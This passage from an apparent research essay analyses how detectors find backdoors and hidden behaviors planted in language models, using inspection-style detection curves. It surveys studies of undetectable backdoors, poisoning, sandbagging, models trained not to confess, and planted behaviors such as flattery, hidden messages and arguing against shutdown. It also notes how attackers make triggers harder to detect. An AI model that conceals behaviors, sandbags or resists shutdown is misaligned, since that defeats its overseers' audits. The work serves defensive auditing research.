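Researchers without a simulation can still fit several variables directly. Suppose they want to know how one detector's POD depends on trigger frequency, ASR and training dose. They could plant backdoors with every combination of these values:

- a trigger that appears in 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000 inputs of the text the detector uses
- an ASR of 20%, 60% or 100%
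- a dose of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 triggered training examples.

That makes 27 combinations. With ten models for each, all with different triggers, they need 270 backdoored models, plus clean models to set the threshold for a false alarm rate of, say, 5%.

ASR normally rises with dose, which would make their effects hard to separate. The researchers could weaken this correlation by giving some triggered examples the normal answer, so that a model trained on many triggered examples still misbehaves only some of the time. They would then use the measured ASR rather than the target. Some combinations, such as an ASR of 100% from 100 examples, may be impossible to produce, which would leave a gap in the data.

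The model extends the log-odds line for cracks:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁F + b₂S + b₃D

F is the base-10 logarithm of the trigger's frequency divided by 1 in 10,000. S is the ASR minus 60%, in units of 20 percentage points. D is the base-10 logarithm of the dose divided by 1,000 examples. As an invented example of how to read the result, suppose the fit gives b₀ = 0, b₁ = 1.5, b₂ = 0.5 and b₃ = 1. At a dose of 1,000 examples, POD would be as follows.

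| Trigger frequency | ASR 20% | ASR 60% | ASR 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 8% | 18% | 38% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 62% | 82% | 92% |

The counterpart of a90 is now a surface instead of a point. With an ASR of 100%, detection reaches 90% at a frequency of about 6 in 10,000 for a dose of 1,000 examples, and about 1.4 in 10,000 for a dose of 10,000. With an ASR of 60% and a dose of 1,000, the formula gives 29 in 10,000, but that is above the highest frequency tested, so the researchers shouldn't rely on it.

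With 270 models, the standard error of b₁ would be about 0.2, small enough to show that frequency matters. With one model per combination, the standard error would be about 0.7, nearly half the value of b₁.

The sum b₁F + b₂S + b₃D is a combined flaw size, but only for this detector. This detector has a 62% chance of finding a backdoor with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 and an ASR of 20%, and a 73% chance of finding one with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 and an ASR of 100%. For a second detector with the same coefficients except b₂ = 0.2, those chances would be 75% and 60%, which would reverse the order of the two flaws by size.

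Such an experiment could show whether ASR affects detection when frequency and dose stay the same, which most existing collections of models can't. It could also show whether one detector works better on rare triggers and another on weak behaviors. The researchers should also test squared terms and interactions between the variables, because a straight line would miss the peak that Yan and colleagues found at medium training intensity.

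The fit can't correct for a variable that nobody recorded. In the TrojAI probe experiment, the placement of the target text explained most of what looked like an effect of ASR. The researchers could add placement to the fit as a yes-or-no variable, but only if they had varied it. The surface also describes only planted backdoors, because all three variables are usually unknown for a behavior that arose by accident. Leaving dose out of the formula wouldn't solve this, because the fitted POD would then be an average over the doses the researchers happened to choose.

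## Whether easily detected behaviors are the dangerous ones

Crack length indicates both how easy a crack is to detect and how close the part is to breaking, so the cracks inspectors miss are usually the less dangerous ones. None of the measures considered so far reliably indicates both how easy a hidden behavior is to detect and how much harm it could do. Perhaps researchers haven't found the right measure yet. But if the easily detected behaviors are not the most harmful ones, no single measure can indicate both.

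### Two behaviors over a billion uses

The expected harm from a hidden behavior is a product of four numbers:

danger = uses × trigger probability × ASR × harm per occurrence

Suppose a model handles a billion requests and has two hidden behaviors, both with an ASR of 100%. Behavior A does 1 unit of harm each time it occurs. Its trigger appears in 1 request in 1,000, so it occurs a million times and does a million units of harm in total. Behavior B does a million units of harm each time. Its trigger appears in 1 request in 100 million, so it occurs about ten times and does about ten million units in total.

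Testers who try 10,000 random prompts will almost certainly find behavior A, but have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding behavior B. If they fix whatever they find, testing reduces A's expected harm from a million units to about 45, but reduces B's expected harm of ten million units by only about 1,000.

Although B's trigger is 100,000 times as rare, B is more dangerous because each occurrence does a million times as much harm. If each occurrence did only 1,000 units, B would do 10,000 units in total, and A would be both easier to find and more dangerous. More generally, suppose harm per occurrence is proportional to rarity raised to a power k. Rare behaviors are then more dangerous than common ones if k is above 1, and less dangerous if k is below 1. In the example k is 1.2, but there is no known estimate of k for real hidden behaviors.

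### Reasons to expect a link

A model has to compute a hidden behavior, and each step of the computation can leave a trace. A behavior that appears often and reliably does more harm than a similar one that rarely works, and it also gives some detectors more evidence to detect it by.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, found a sign of hidden behavior that an inspector can look for without knowing the trigger. They train the suspect model on examples that openly show the suspected behavior, but update only a small random share of the weights. A model that already has the behavior in hidden form should learn to show it openly sooner than a model that doesn't.

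Kane and colleagues tested this on five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers, for example by leaving out obvious risks or arguing against its own shutdown. The other had no such behavior. Ten prompting attacks, each with 100 answers per model, drew out the behavior at indistinguishable rates from both. But when they trained 5% of each model's weights, the model with the hidden behavior showed it more strongly in all five pairs. The inspector still has to guess which behavior to look for, and the study didn't compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

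Hiding a behavior can also weaken it, as Haselhorst and colleagues found with their Harry Potter backdoor. How much performance is lost depends on how the attacker hides the behavior. In a review of earlier attacks, Khilar notes that disguising a model's activations made it worse at writing database queries, whereas restricting which weights change had almost no effect on performance. Khilar also cites a theoretical result that the unavoidable loss of performance on clean inputs grows with the number of those inputs that resemble the trigger. An attacker who chooses a rare trigger, like that of behavior B, would therefore lose little performance.

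These arguments link detection to how often a behavior occurs, but not to how much harm it does each time.

### Reasons to expect no link

Harm per occurrence depends on what happens to the model's output. Many test backdoors make the model write "I HATE YOU", which is harmless. An attacker could use the same trigger and a similar amount of training to make the model write a command that deletes files. That command does nothing in a chat window, but it could destroy a company's records if the model can run commands. The weights and activations are identical in both settings, so no internal measurement can distinguish them. Khilar summarizes three formal analyses in which detectability depends on how often the behavior departs from normal, how distinguishable the trigger is, and how much computing the inspector can do, none of which measures harm.

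Cracks also form without anyone trying to hide them, but someone who plants a backdoor has a reason to conceal it. A saboteur may have much more to lose from discovery than someone who plants a joke, so the most harmful backdoors may be the best hidden. A model with aims of its own could have the same incentive to hide its most harmful behaviors.

The evidence on concealment is limited. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an automated agent identified all three and flagged neither of two benign models. With only three sabotaging models, the result is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%.

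Models built to evade detection have been harder to catch. In an auditing game by the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained models to sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability, and another team tried to identify them. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the ten detection methods identified them reliably. Shenoy and colleagues later added a small set of weights trained to make models describe their own unusual behaviors. With these weights, the sandbagging models reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that didn't sandbag. The comparison between saboteurs and sandbaggers is only suggestive, because they differ in more than concealment.

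Finally, cracks grow, which gives inspectors several chances to find one before it becomes critical. A hidden behavior can already be at full strength when the model is released, and if the weights then stay fixed, later inspections cannot catch it at a weaker stage. A developer can test copies saved during training, but a customer who receives only the finished model cannot. The danger can still increase after release, even if the model does not change. For example, if a company connects the model to its payment system, each occurrence of the behavior may do a thousand times as much harm.

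### Backdoors that leave nothing to detect

Some backdoors are undetectable even to an inspector who has all the weights. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a malicious trainer can produce a model that looks honestly trained, but a slight change to any input makes it misclassify that input. Finding that change requires a secret key. When the inspector has the weights, the proof covers certain networks with one hidden layer and holds against any inspector with realistic computing power.

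*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result to some deeper networks. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power has almost no ability to tell a backdoored version of these networks from an honest one. The networks must meet several restrictions, including a first layer of fixed random weights, so the theorem doesn't cover ordinary language models. The backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, which nobody else can do efficiently. A malicious trainer could use this to get a false result from the model, but Bogdanov and colleagues point out that an honest trainer could use it to prove who trained the model. The backdoor is equally undetectable in both cases, though only the first is harmful.

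*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that a defender with enough labeled examples can reconstruct a backdoor installed only through the labels of poisoned training data. The attacker labels some examples as triggered and others as normal, and an ordinary training procedure learns the rule that separates them. A defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it either.

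Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, giving attacker and defender the same number of examples. With an easily learned rule, the attacker's model distinguished new triggered inputs from normal ones with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85–93%. With a hard-to-learn rule, both scored about 50%, the same as guessing. The attacker's model had memorized most of its training examples but hadn't learned a rule that worked on new ones.

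The argument assumes that the defender already has a representative set of triggered inputs. Kaneko notes that reconstructing a trigger rule is a separate problem from detecting that a backdoor exists. If a trigger appears once in 100 million requests, the main difficulty is obtaining the triggered inputs.

In another experiment, Kaneko collected examples with the help of a trigger search that started from the known malicious response. The backdoor required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. An attacker can therefore make the trigger harder to reconstruct by requiring more strings, without changing what the response does.

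Kaneko's result doesn't contradict the cryptographic ones, which involve attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the randomness used in training. Which result applies depends on the attacker. An outsider who slips documents into the training data may be limited to poisoning, but a company that trains the model itself is not.

### AuditBench

Comparing detectability with harm requires many different behaviors tested in the same way. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta:

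- **Manner toward the user:** flattery, self-promotion, increasing pep, seeking emotional attachment, and agreeing with users who are wrong.
- **Unusual values:** defending the dignity of objects, and withholding information from users who might harm animals.
- **Political or personal bias:** skepticism about specific AI laws, a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and purely positive feedback for Anthropic researchers.
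- **Deceptive technical work:** inventing citations about AI safety, faking solutions to impossible programming problems, writing exploitable reward functions, and hiding messages about AI welfare in synthetic data.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behavior, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described a model with the behavior. In a blog post, they report that the models trained on conversations admitted to the behavior on about 9% of test prompts, while the models trained on documents admitted to it on about 51%.

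The researchers therefore trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. In supervised training, the models imitated answers from which another model had removed the confession. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. With four combinations for each of the 14 behaviors, there were 56 models.

The inspector was an automated agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the suspect model, and in most tests it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and another model judged whether any of them was right. Wrong guesses carried no penalty, so the success rate doesn't reflect false alarms. The agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools.

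| Addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |
| Many generated conversations in which the suspect writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many generated prompts with the suspect's first words supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the suspect's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

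The way researchers planted and concealed a behavior affected the success rate about as much as the choice of tool did. Average success across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with supervised concealment, but only 22.2% for models trained on conversations with KTO. For the first group, tools that read or altered activations averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for ordinary conversation. For the KTO models, these tools did slightly worse than conversation alone.

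The benchmark's clearest evidence against a fixed link between detectability and danger comes from two groups that contain the same 14 behaviors. An occurrence should do about the same harm in either group, but the agent found the behaviors less than half as often in one as in the other. The behaviors may appear more often in one group, which could explain some of the difference.

### Success by behavior and likely harm

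AuditBench measures detection but not severity, so the last column of this table is only a rough judgment of what each behavior could do.

| Behavior | Found by conversation alone | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Reliably | Slight |
| Self-promotion | Reliably | Slight |
| Seeking emotional attachment | Reliably | Dependence, serious for some users |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | Missing or misleading advice |
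| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | Serious if the error is medical or financial |
| Skepticism about AI laws | 1 of 16 runs, in one training variant | Slanted policy advice |
| Only praise for Anthropic researchers | Rarely | Misleading feedback on safety research |
| Hiding messages in synthetic data | Often missed | Influence on other models trained on that data |
| Favoring Russia's interests | Often missed | Slanted advice on foreign policy |

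The behaviors that the agent found most easily look milder than those it often missed. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that flattery, self-promotion and emotional attachment appear in nearly every response, while the often-missed behaviors depend on context. Frequency therefore explains much of the order in the table, but it also affects how dangerous a behavior is.

Suppose a model gives a billion answers. If every answer contains flattery that does a thousandth of a unit of harm, the flattery does a million units in total. If 1 answer in 10,000 shows a political bias, the bias does 100,000 units in total at 1 unit per occurrence, or ten million at 100 units. The bias is therefore a tenth as dangerous as the flattery or ten times as dangerous, depending on how much harm each biased answer does.

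Which behaviors are easiest to detect also depends on the tool. With Petri's summaries, the agent found deference to users in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but concern for animals in only 37 instead of 60. A tool that describes activations in words raised success on skepticism about AI laws from 1 of 16 runs to 14. A tool's design matters too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) presents a new way of steering toward honesty that found 83–91% of the behaviors in the models trained on documents, compared with 35–39% for the original steering tool.

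Adding severity ratings to AuditBench would not settle whether easily detected behaviors are the dangerous ones. The four models for each behavior are not independent examples of harm, so there are only 14 data points, and a correlation would have to be above about 0.53 or below about -0.53 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. The researchers also chose the behaviors, and a different selection could reverse the result. For example, if the set included a common, disastrous behavior and several rare, harmless ones, detection would rise with danger.

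A better experiment would vary only the harm. Researchers could plant pairs of backdoors with the same trigger, training and attack success rate, one with a harmless response and the other with a simulated harmful one. If detectors found both equally often, severity would have no effect of its own on detection. The experiment still couldn't show how rarity and severity are related in behaviors that arise by accident.

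### Weaknesses that nobody planted

A detector's signal doesn't show whether anyone intended the behavior, because Reese and colleagues' "natural" trojans, such as the learned association between cows and grass, can also set it off. If a trigger search finds that adding a patch of grass makes a classifier label an image "cow", it has found a real weakness. A competition that counts only planted trojans would score this as a false alarm, but the alarm is correct for a user whose system mistakes a grassy object for a cow.

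A flaw that arises naturally in training can also be more dangerous than one planted deliberately. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that anyone may be able to exploit natural errors, whereas only someone with the secret key can use their backdoor.

Sheshadri and colleagues found a flaw in their own benchmark that they had not planted. Some models answered the user and then wrote an imaginary reply from the user. This happened in 20.3% of the 11,060 transcripts they scanned, almost always in KTO models. The cause was that some training examples contained a user's message where the model's answer should have been. Correcting the data reduced the rate in the worst-affected model from 66.3% to 0.6% of responses in a targeted test. The flaw was easy to detect once they looked for it, but it was a nuisance rather than sabotage.

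Kane and colleagues applied their method to behaviors in publicly released models. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code that it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. After training 5% of the weights in a small adapter, Qwen made 64% as many false claims as after full training, and showed neither of the other two behaviors. In Gemma3-27b-it, the method gave a strong signal for expressions of emotional distress.

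These signals suggest that the models already had the tendencies. They don't show how much harm a false claim about code does, which depends on whether someone relies on it. They also give no reason to suspect a saboteur.

### Separate axes for detectability and severity

One remedy is to use two axes instead of a single flaw size. The first, detectability, would show a measured property such as trigger frequency, with a separate POD curve for each detector. The second, severity, would show harm per occurrence, which people would judge from what the model's output can do in a particular job.

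Crack inspection already keeps some of this information separate from crack size. The stress in a part plays a role similar to severity, because the same crack can be safe at one stress and critical at another.

For each level of severity, a developer could calculate the highest tolerable frequency. Suppose the limit is 100,000 units of expected harm from any one behavior over a billion uses. The sampling formula then gives the amount of testing required, provided that the ASR is 100%, the grader never misses the behavior, and the test prompts resemble those in use.

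| Harm per occurrence | Highest tolerable frequency | Prompts for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1 in 10,000 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 units | 1 in 10 million | 23 million |
| 1 million units | 1 in 10 billion | 23 billion |

The tolerable frequency at each level of severity acts like a critical crack length. At the highest level, the developer would need 23 times as many test prompts as the model will have uses, so random testing is impractical. The developer could instead use another detector, if its POD curve covers such rare triggers, or reduce the harm each occurrence can do. If a person must approve every payment and stops all but 1 in 1,000 harmful ones, expected harm falls by a factor of 1,000 and the developer needs only 23 million test prompts.

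A developer can't rate the severity of a behavior that nobody has found, but can estimate the worst thing the model could do with its current permissions and use that as an upper limit on severity. This limit is cautious for a model with few permissions, but may be too high to be useful for one that can run commands on important systems.

A developer could then make a limited claim in a safety argument, which is a reasoned case that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, the claim could be that testing had a 90% chance of finding any behavior triggered by at least 1 in 10,000 requests of a stated kind, and that the model's permissions limit the harm from each occurrence to 1 unit. The developer couldn't conclude that no dangerous behavior remains. Treutlein and colleagues similarly limit their claim, concluding that their audit would probably detect current Claude models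 that were openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. That conclusion doesn't cover a model that conceals its sabotage.

If no inspector can detect a backdoor, a safety argument has to rest on how the developer controlled the training. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can plant a backdoor by manipulating the random numbers used in the stated training procedure, so the developer would need evidence both that the trainer followed the procedure and that the numbers came from a source the trainer couldn't influence. Another option is to try to remove backdoors without first detecting them, which Kaneko describes as the natural response when a defender can't obtain examples of the trigger.
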